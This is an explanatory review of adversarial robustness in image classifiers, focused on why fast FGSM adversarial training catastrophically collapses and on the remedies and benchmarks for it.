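Transfer learning takes a network trained on a large dataset and adapts it to a new task by further training, or fine-tuning. The survey reports that robust ImageNet networks often fine-tune better than ordinary ones, even though they are less accurate on ImageNet itself. Some of their robustness also carries over to the new task. Small perturbation budgets generally gave the best results, because robustness and accuracy on the original task both help, and a large budget reduces accuracy too much. According to the survey, robust networks may have learned more meaningful features, but the exact reason is unknown.

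*A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) reports more mixed results. It compares 40 pre-trained networks on six datasets, using two adversarial training losses and three fine-tuning procedures, for 1,440 configurations. The tests cover clean images, three kinds of attack and common corruptions such as blur and snow. Robust pre-training clearly performed best when computation was scarce. With 50 epochs of full fine-tuning, ordinary supervised pre-training on large datasets performed best, and robust pre-training had limited benefits in larger networks.

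The benchmark doesn't directly test the survey's claim. It measures which starting point gives the most robust result after adversarial fine-tuning, whereas the survey was mainly about accuracy on the new task. Only five of the 40 networks had robust pre-training, and the largest had about 90 million parameters.

Starting from an ordinary network also has a risk. A conference paper listed by Mila, an AI institute in Quebec, reports that adversarial fine-tuning of non-robust networks can perform very badly, even with small perturbations, because the adversarial objective makes it harder for the network to learn the new task early in training. Varying the perturbation budget during training prevented this in experiments on six networks and five datasets. An ordinary network can be a good starting point, but it needs more careful training than a robust one.

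### Noise, blur and bad weather

The survey's third practical claim concerns natural damage to images. Its case is strongest for random noise, where a formula links the average case to the worst case. Random changes to the inputs of a linear classifier mostly cancel out, as Goodfellow and colleagues pointed out. With D input values, random noise must therefore travel about √D times as far as the shortest perturbation to reach the boundary:

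length of random noise needed ≈ c · √D · margin,

where c is a constant that does not depend on D. The law also holds for non-linear classifiers whose boundaries have low curvature near the data.

A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 values, so √D is about 55. If the margin is 0.2, the random noise must have a length of about 11, up to the constant in the formula. Noise of that length changes each value by about 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1, which appears as heavy grain. Doubling the margin doubles the noise that the network can withstand. According to the survey, some researchers reverse the explanation and treat limited robustness to noise as the cause of adversarial examples. The formula can't show which causes the other, because it only describes how the two quantities rise and fall together.

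No such formula exists for fog, blur or image compression. A standard test called ImageNet-C applies 15 kinds of corruption to images at five levels of severity. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues report that adversarially trained networks lose less accuracy than ordinary ones when images are corrupted. But networks trained against strong attacks still do poorly overall, and training against weaker ones gives better results. Mild training seems to make a network rely less on accidental patterns such as texture, though it gives less protection against deliberate attacks. Adversarial training did not improve accuracy on some tests with naturally different images.

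*A Guide to Robust Generalization* used the same perturbation budget, 4/255 per pixel, in all its adversarial training, so it cannot show whether mild training is better than strong. It also notes that, for networks trained from scratch, robustness to artificial corruptions has only weakly predicted robustness to natural changes, though the link is stronger when a test covers many kinds of corruption.

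Ortiz-Jiménez later worked on a more direct approach called PRIME, which he and his co-authors presented at the computer vision conference ECCV in 2022. It aims to make networks robust to common corruptions by training them on images altered with simple transformations, and it doesn't require an attacker.

### Must robustness cost accuracy?

All three practical uses would be more attractive if robust networks were as accurate as ordinary ones. In the margin experiments, adversarial training lowered accuracy on unperturbed data. Researchers disagree about whether such losses are unavoidable.

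Whether robustness lowers accuracy depends on the data, as an example with two pixels shows. Suppose the first pixel predicts the label 90% of the time and an attacker cannot change it, while the second always predicts the label but an attacker can reverse it. A classifier that uses the second pixel has a clean accuracy of 100% and a robust accuracy of zero. One that uses the first scores 90% on both, so robustness lowers clean accuracy by ten points. If the first pixel always predicted the label, a classifier could be robust without losing accuracy, although ordinary training might still produce one that uses the second. Ilyas and colleagues describe mathematical examples of both situations.

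The survey left open which situation real images resemble, which is an empirical question. People recognise objects accurately and are not easily fooled by perturbations designed for networks, which suggests that robust features could be enough. The survey also reports that extra training data, even without labels, narrows the accuracy gap. But some theoretical work finds data distributions for which more data lowers the clean accuracy of adversarially trained models, mainly when the perturbation budget is very large.

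Gorton and Lewis argue that if superposition is the main cause of adversarial examples, the trade-off between robustness and accuracy is unavoidable, because a network without superposition can store fewer features. But in the artificial task of Stevinson and colleagues, widening a layer to one dimension per class removed the adversarial examples without lowering accuracy. Nobody knows how wide a network would have to be to do the same for photographs, where the number of useful features is unknown.

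## Why does fast adversarial training suddenly fail?

Adversarial training with FGSM needs two gradient computations per batch, one for the attack and one to update the weights. Ten-step PGD needs eleven, so it should take about 5.5 times as long. Lin, Yu and colleagues measured nearly that ratio on CIFAR-10 in *Layer-Aware Analysis of Catastrophic Overfitting* (2024), with 11.0 seconds per epoch for FGSM and 59.1 for ten-step PGD.

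In catastrophic overfitting, a network's robust accuracy under PGD climbs for some epochs and then drops to about zero, while its accuracy under FGSM, the attack used in training, goes up. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training*, report a network that finished training with 76.6% accuracy under FGSM and 0.0% under PGD, so monitoring FGSM accuracy alone would have missed the failure. Its clean accuracy was 80.8%, up from 54.7% when it was most robust.

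By 2022, researchers had two explanations for the collapse, but neither was sufficient. One was that FGSM's perturbations lacked variety. The corresponding remedy was to add random noise to the image before the FGSM step. According to *SORA* (2026), Wong and colleagues showed in 2020 that this could prevent the collapse. In tests by Lin and colleagues, networks trained this way had a robust accuracy of 42.9% at a budget of 8/255, but none at 12/255.

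The other explanation was that the loss becomes highly curved, so FGSM's straight-line approximation no longer finds damaging perturbations. This is a good description of how the attack fails, but it doesn't explain why the network becomes so curved or why PGD training usually avoids the same problem.

### Planting a pattern in the images

In *Catastrophic overfitting is a bug but also a feature*, the workshop version of the 2023 study, Ortiz-Jimenez, de Jorge and colleagues (2022) looked for the cause in the data. They argued that observation alone could not separate the effects of the data, the attack and the training dynamics, so they tried to produce the collapse at budgets below 8/255, where FGSM training on CIFAR-10 normally works.

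They added a pattern to each image x that gave away its class y:

x̃ = x + β · v(y).

The researchers built one pattern v for each class from low-frequency DCT waves and rounded every value to +1 or −1, so the pattern shifts each pixel value up or down by exactly β. The strength β is therefore on the same scale as the budget ε. They then trained a PreActResNet-18 with FGSM at many combinations of β and ε, and attacked it with 50-step PGD from ten random starts.

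At ε = 4/255 and 6/255, the outcome depended on how β compared with ε. When β was well below ε, the network did not use the patterns and was about as accurate and robust as one trained on ordinary CIFAR-10. When β was well above ε, the network could classify by the patterns alone, and both clean and robust accuracy were high. When β was close to ε, and typically slightly larger, robust accuracy fell to zero. At ε = 2/255, robust accuracy did not collapse at any value of β. At ε = 8/255, where training on ordinary images already causes a collapse, it collapsed at most values of β.

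A simplified case in the paper helps to explain the middle regime. It has two classes, a linear classifier and a budget on the total length of the perturbation. The pattern u has length 1, and the researchers add βu to images of one class and subtract it from images of the other. The classifier looks only at how much of u an image contains. The photograph itself already contains some of u, anywhere from −γ to γ. An image of the first class therefore scores at least β − γ, and an attacker can lower that score by ε. The pattern alone is enough for robust classification only if

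β ≥ ε + γ.

Take an overlap γ of 0.1 and a budget ε of 0.2, and consider the photograph that most contradicts its pattern:

| Pattern strength β | Score without attack | Score under attack |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | −0.05 (wrong) | −0.25 (wrong) |
| 0.25 | 0.15 (right) | −0.05 (wrong) |
| 0.35 | 0.25 (right) | 0.05 (right) |

In the middle row, β is slightly larger than ε. The pattern is enough to classify every clean image correctly but fails under attack, so a robust network must also use something in the photograph. The bound shows only when the easy feature stops being sufficient. We can't use it to predict that training will collapse, because it concerns a fixed classifier.

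### From mixed features to a useless attack

Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues propose that this need to combine features causes the collapse. The network first learns the easy pattern. Because the attack makes the pattern unreliable, the network adds harder features from the photographs, and combining the two makes the loss more curved. Eventually the loss is so curved that FGSM produces training images that are barely adversarial. The network then drops the harder features because the pattern is enough to classify clean images.

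A constructed dataset in the workshop paper shows why combining features can require a more complicated function. Each input has one number and a string of bits, and the label is 1 if the number is positive. A simple threshold on the number is therefore perfectly accurate on clean inputs. However, an attacker with a budget of 0.1 can push a number between 0 and 0.1 across zero, though not one between 0.2 and 0.3. The researchers arranged the bits so that checking for an odd count of ones among certain positions gives the right label for numbers near zero and the wrong label for the rest. Their robust classifier uses the number when it is far from zero and the bits when it is near, and computing the label from the bits is highly non-linear.

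To check which features real networks were using, the researchers set β to 8/255 and ε to 6/255 and tested each network on three versions of the CIFAR-10 test set. One had the correct patterns, one had no patterns, and in the third each class carried another class's pattern. A network trained without attacks was almost perfect on the first, close to chance on the second and almost always wrong on the third, so it was using only the patterns. A PGD-trained network did better than chance on all three and best on the first, which means it used both the patterns and the photographs.

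The FGSM-trained network at first behaved like the PGD-trained one. Then, near epoch 8 in the journal version, its robust accuracy collapsed. Its accuracy on plain images and on images with mismatched patterns also fell. The network had lost what it had learned about the photographs and now behaved much like one trained without attacks.

The curvature measurements fit the proposed order of events. The researchers took 100 fixed training images and measured how sharply the slope of the loss changed in the most curved direction. Curvature rose steeply at first under both kinds of training. It then levelled off with PGD, but with FGSM it shot up at the collapse and ended about 100 times as high. PGD can still find high-loss points on a curved surface, and training on those points limits the curvature.

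FGSM's perturbations also changed. Before the collapse, they visibly resembled the planted patterns, as one would expect if the network relied on those patterns. Afterwards they looked like noise, even though the network relied on the patterns more than ever.

In the best test of the feature explanation, the researchers removed the overlap by deleting the part of every photograph that lay along the planted patterns, then added the patterns as before. This made γ zero, so combining the patterns with the rest of the photograph no longer had any benefit. None of the combinations of β and ε that they tried caused a collapse, and curvature stayed low under both FGSM and PGD. The control also removed some of the photographs' coarse content, so it changed two things at once. Still, it is hard to see how anyone could have predicted this result from the weakness of FGSM alone.

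### Does this happen in ordinary photographs?

These experiments show that a certain kind of feature can cause the collapse, but not that such features cause it on unmodified CIFAR-10 at 8/255. The planted patterns are perfectly correlated with the labels and a linear classifier can separate them, and nobody has identified similar patterns in the original images.

Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues had anticipated part of this objection. In the workshop paper, they wrote that identifying easy and hard features directly in a vision dataset is difficult, if not impossible, which is why they and others manipulate the data instead. Earlier researchers had also seen the same rise in non-linearity on natural images. This makes the explanation plausible, but the rise could have a different cause there.

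The workshop paper's introduction concludes that catastrophic overfitting "can be" a consequence of the interaction between easy and hard features. The journal version changes this to "is", though the workshop paper also uses "is" a page later. "Can be" fits the evidence better, and the journal version's title claims only that discriminative non-robust features can induce catastrophic overfitting.

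One experiment in the journal version uses no planted features. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues removed the high frequencies from CIFAR-10, as in the 2020 margin study, and trained with FGSM. At ε = 8/255, this raised robust accuracy from 0.0% to 47.0%. Changing the photographs alone can therefore prevent the collapse, which supports the claim about natural data much more directly than the experiments with planted features do.

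At 16/255, robust accuracy stayed at 0.0% even with the same filter. Perhaps the coarse patterns that survive an attack at 8/255 don't survive one at 16/255, which would leave the network with the same problem as before. Filtering also leaves fewer directions in which the images vary, which might keep the loss flatter for reasons unrelated to combining features. The test doesn't distinguish between these possibilities.

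Later measurements on ordinary CIFAR-10 support parts of this chain of events. In *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, Pan (2026) saved networks every few dozen batches during plain FGSM training and measured the cosine between the FGSM and PGD attack directions, which is 1 when they agree and 0 when they are unrelated. The cosine fell from 0.79 to 0.32 over 200 to 300 batches, and robust accuracy dropped only afterwards. So the attack weakened before the network lost robustness, as Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues had proposed.

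*Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) tracked features that several classes share and found that the network almost completely forgets them when the collapse happens. This resembles the loss of hard features in the planted data. But the forgetting may be a result of the collapse, and neither study shows that combining features made the loss curved.

### Keeping the attack accurate

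If FGSM fails because the loss is too curved, an obvious remedy is to penalize the curvature. GradAlign, which Andriushchenko and Flammarion introduced in 2020, compares the gradient at an image with the gradient at a random nearby point. Its penalty is proportional to

1 − cos(∇L(x), ∇L(x + η)),

where η is the random displacement. If the loss is linear, the two gradients are identical and the penalty is zero. For the one-pixel loss δ − δ², which defeated FGSM at a budget of 1, the slope is +1 at the start and −1 at the edge of the budget. The gradients point in opposite directions, the cosine is −1 and the penalty reaches its maximum of 2. Training against this penalty keeps the straight-line approximation accurate, but the extra gradients are expensive. Lin and colleagues measured 36.1 seconds per epoch, more than three times the cost of FGSM alone.

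N-FGSM, which de Jorge and colleagues proposed in 2022, takes about as much compute as FGSM. It adds random noise of up to twice the budget ε to each pixel, takes the FGSM step from there, and doesn't clip the result back to the budget. The older random-start method limited the noise to ε and clipped the result. N-FGSM probably works better because the network trains on points scattered over a wider region around each image, which makes it harder for the loss to bend sharply just where FGSM computes its gradient.

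Lin and colleagues compared these methods at four budgets on CIFAR-10. They measured robust accuracy at the end of training with AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks:

| Training method | ε = 8/255 | 12/255 | 16/255 | 32/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| FGSM with random start | 42.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| N-FGSM | 44.2% | 30.3% | 18.6% | 0.0% |
| GradAlign | 44.8% | 29.9% | 19.1% | 6.7% |
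| N-FGSM with LAP | 45.0% | 30.6% | 19.6% | 8.9% |
| PGD, ten steps | 46.4% | 33.1% | 22.0% | 10.9% |

Each remedy extends the range of safe budgets, but some are less reliable than others. GradAlign avoided the collapse at 16/255 here, but Zhao and colleagues, who used a different network, report that it collapsed in all three of their runs at that budget.

### Shortcuts in the weights

LAP, in the table above, is based on a different explanation of where in the network the damage occurs. Lin and colleagues slightly disturbed the weights of one layer at a time and measured how much the loss changed. The early layers, which had been the most stable, became sensitive first and ended up the most distorted. The largest singular values of their filters, which measure how strongly a filter can amplify its input, nearly tripled.

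The researchers attribute this to "pseudo-robust shortcuts", a reliance on certain large weights that defeats FGSM without making the network robust. To test this, they deleted the largest 10% of the weights in the first five layers of a collapsed network. Accuracy under FGSM fell by 22 points, while accuracy under PGD rose to 2.65%. Deleting small weights had almost no effect, and deleting large weights had less effect in the late layers than in the early ones. So large early weights help the network resist FGSM. But 2.65% is a very small recovery, and I don't think it is enough to support the claim that reliance on these weights triggers the collapse.

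LAP itself is stronger evidence. During training, it disturbs the weights in the direction that raises the loss, most strongly in the early layers, so that no stable shortcut can form. This prevented the collapse at every budget in the table. LAP computes the disturbances together with the FGSM attack and adds only about 7% to the training time.

The layer account and the feature account are compatible, since a shortcut in the early layers could be what lets a network do without the hard features. Lin and colleagues don't explain why the shortcut forms, whereas Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues offer a reason but don't locate it in the network.

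FGSM computes each perturbation from the correct label, so the perturbation may carry information about that label. In *Investigating Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training*, He, Li and colleagues (2023) call this self-information. They found that the channels that recognise it come to dominate, while those that process the image are suppressed.

Zhao and colleagues compare the collapse to a backdoor, a hidden trigger that a network has learned to associate with a label. They propose that FGSM's perturbations contain a faint pattern for each class and that the network overfits to it. When they penalized perturbations for resembling the average perturbation of their class, training at 16/255 no longer collapsed. They take this as confirmation that the triggers exist. However, their plots show that the perturbations of different classes overlap completely after the collapse,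 which fits the noise that Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues saw. Any trigger must therefore be a small part of the perturbation.

Zhao and colleagues also found unusually large deviations among the weights of collapsed networks, consistent with the large weights that Lin and colleagues had found. Penalizing the outlying weights kept training stable in all three runs. But penalties on gradients, class patterns and outlying weights all prevent the collapse, as does extra noise, so the success of any one method is weak evidence for the theory behind it.

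Pan suggests that training doesn't undo the damage because the loss is almost flat between the robust weights and the collapsed ones, which leaves little gradient to move the weights back. During plain FGSM training at 8/255, accuracy under PGD fell from 44% to 11% within 100 batches, while clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%. A running average of the network's weights stayed robust throughout. Pan then moved in a straight line from the averaged weights to the collapsed ones. The training loss changed by no more than 7.5% along the way, but the network lost 69% to 77% of its robustness.

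The remedy is to reset the weights to their running average whenever robust accuracy on a validation set falls more than 8 points below its best value. This fails with plain FGSM, the method in which Pan measured the drift, because the running average eventually drifts too. The reset works only with a training loss that also penalizes differences between the network's outputs on clean and attacked images. With that loss, half the CIFAR-10 runs collapsed without the reset, and none of the four runs with it did.

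### How robust is fast training now?

In *FastAT Benchmark*, Pan and Yao (2026) trained more than twenty methods with the same settings, using a ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10. The results below are for AutoAttack with a perturbation budget of 8/255, with Pan's later method added. NuAT and LIET were the strongest fast methods in the benchmark.

| Method | Robust accuracy | Training time |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 37.3% | 1,996 s |
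| N-FGSM | 47.8% | 1,941 s |
| GradAlign | 48.0% | 5,612 s |
| LIET | 50.0% | 2,605 s |
| NuAT | 50.1% | 2,937 s |
| Pan's reset method | 50.45% | about 3,800 s |
| PGD | 44.3% | 6,954 s |
| PGD with weight averaging | 50.49% | 7,027 s |

FGSM scores 37.3% in Pan and Yao's tests but 0.0% in those by Lin and colleagues, because Pan and Yao kept the most robust network from each run, whereas Lin and colleagues tested the last one. Stopping training early, before robustness collapses, therefore preserves much of FGSM's benefit.

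According to the benchmark's summary, good one-step methods can match or surpass PGD training. They surpass plain PGD, but they also use weight averaging, so the last row is the fairer comparison. The best fast method matches that row on CIFAR-10 with roughly half the compute. On CIFAR-100, Pan's method slightly exceeds it, with 27.15% against 26.90%.

Larger budgets remain harder. At 16/255, the best robust accuracy Zhao and colleagues obtained with their outlier penalty was about 22%. The risk of collapse also remains at 8/255. Pan notes that four successful runs are statistically compatible with a failure rate as high as 53%. One collapsed run in the study kept high robust accuracy on the validation images but lost its robustness on the test images. A reset that relies on validation accuracy can't detect this kind of failure.
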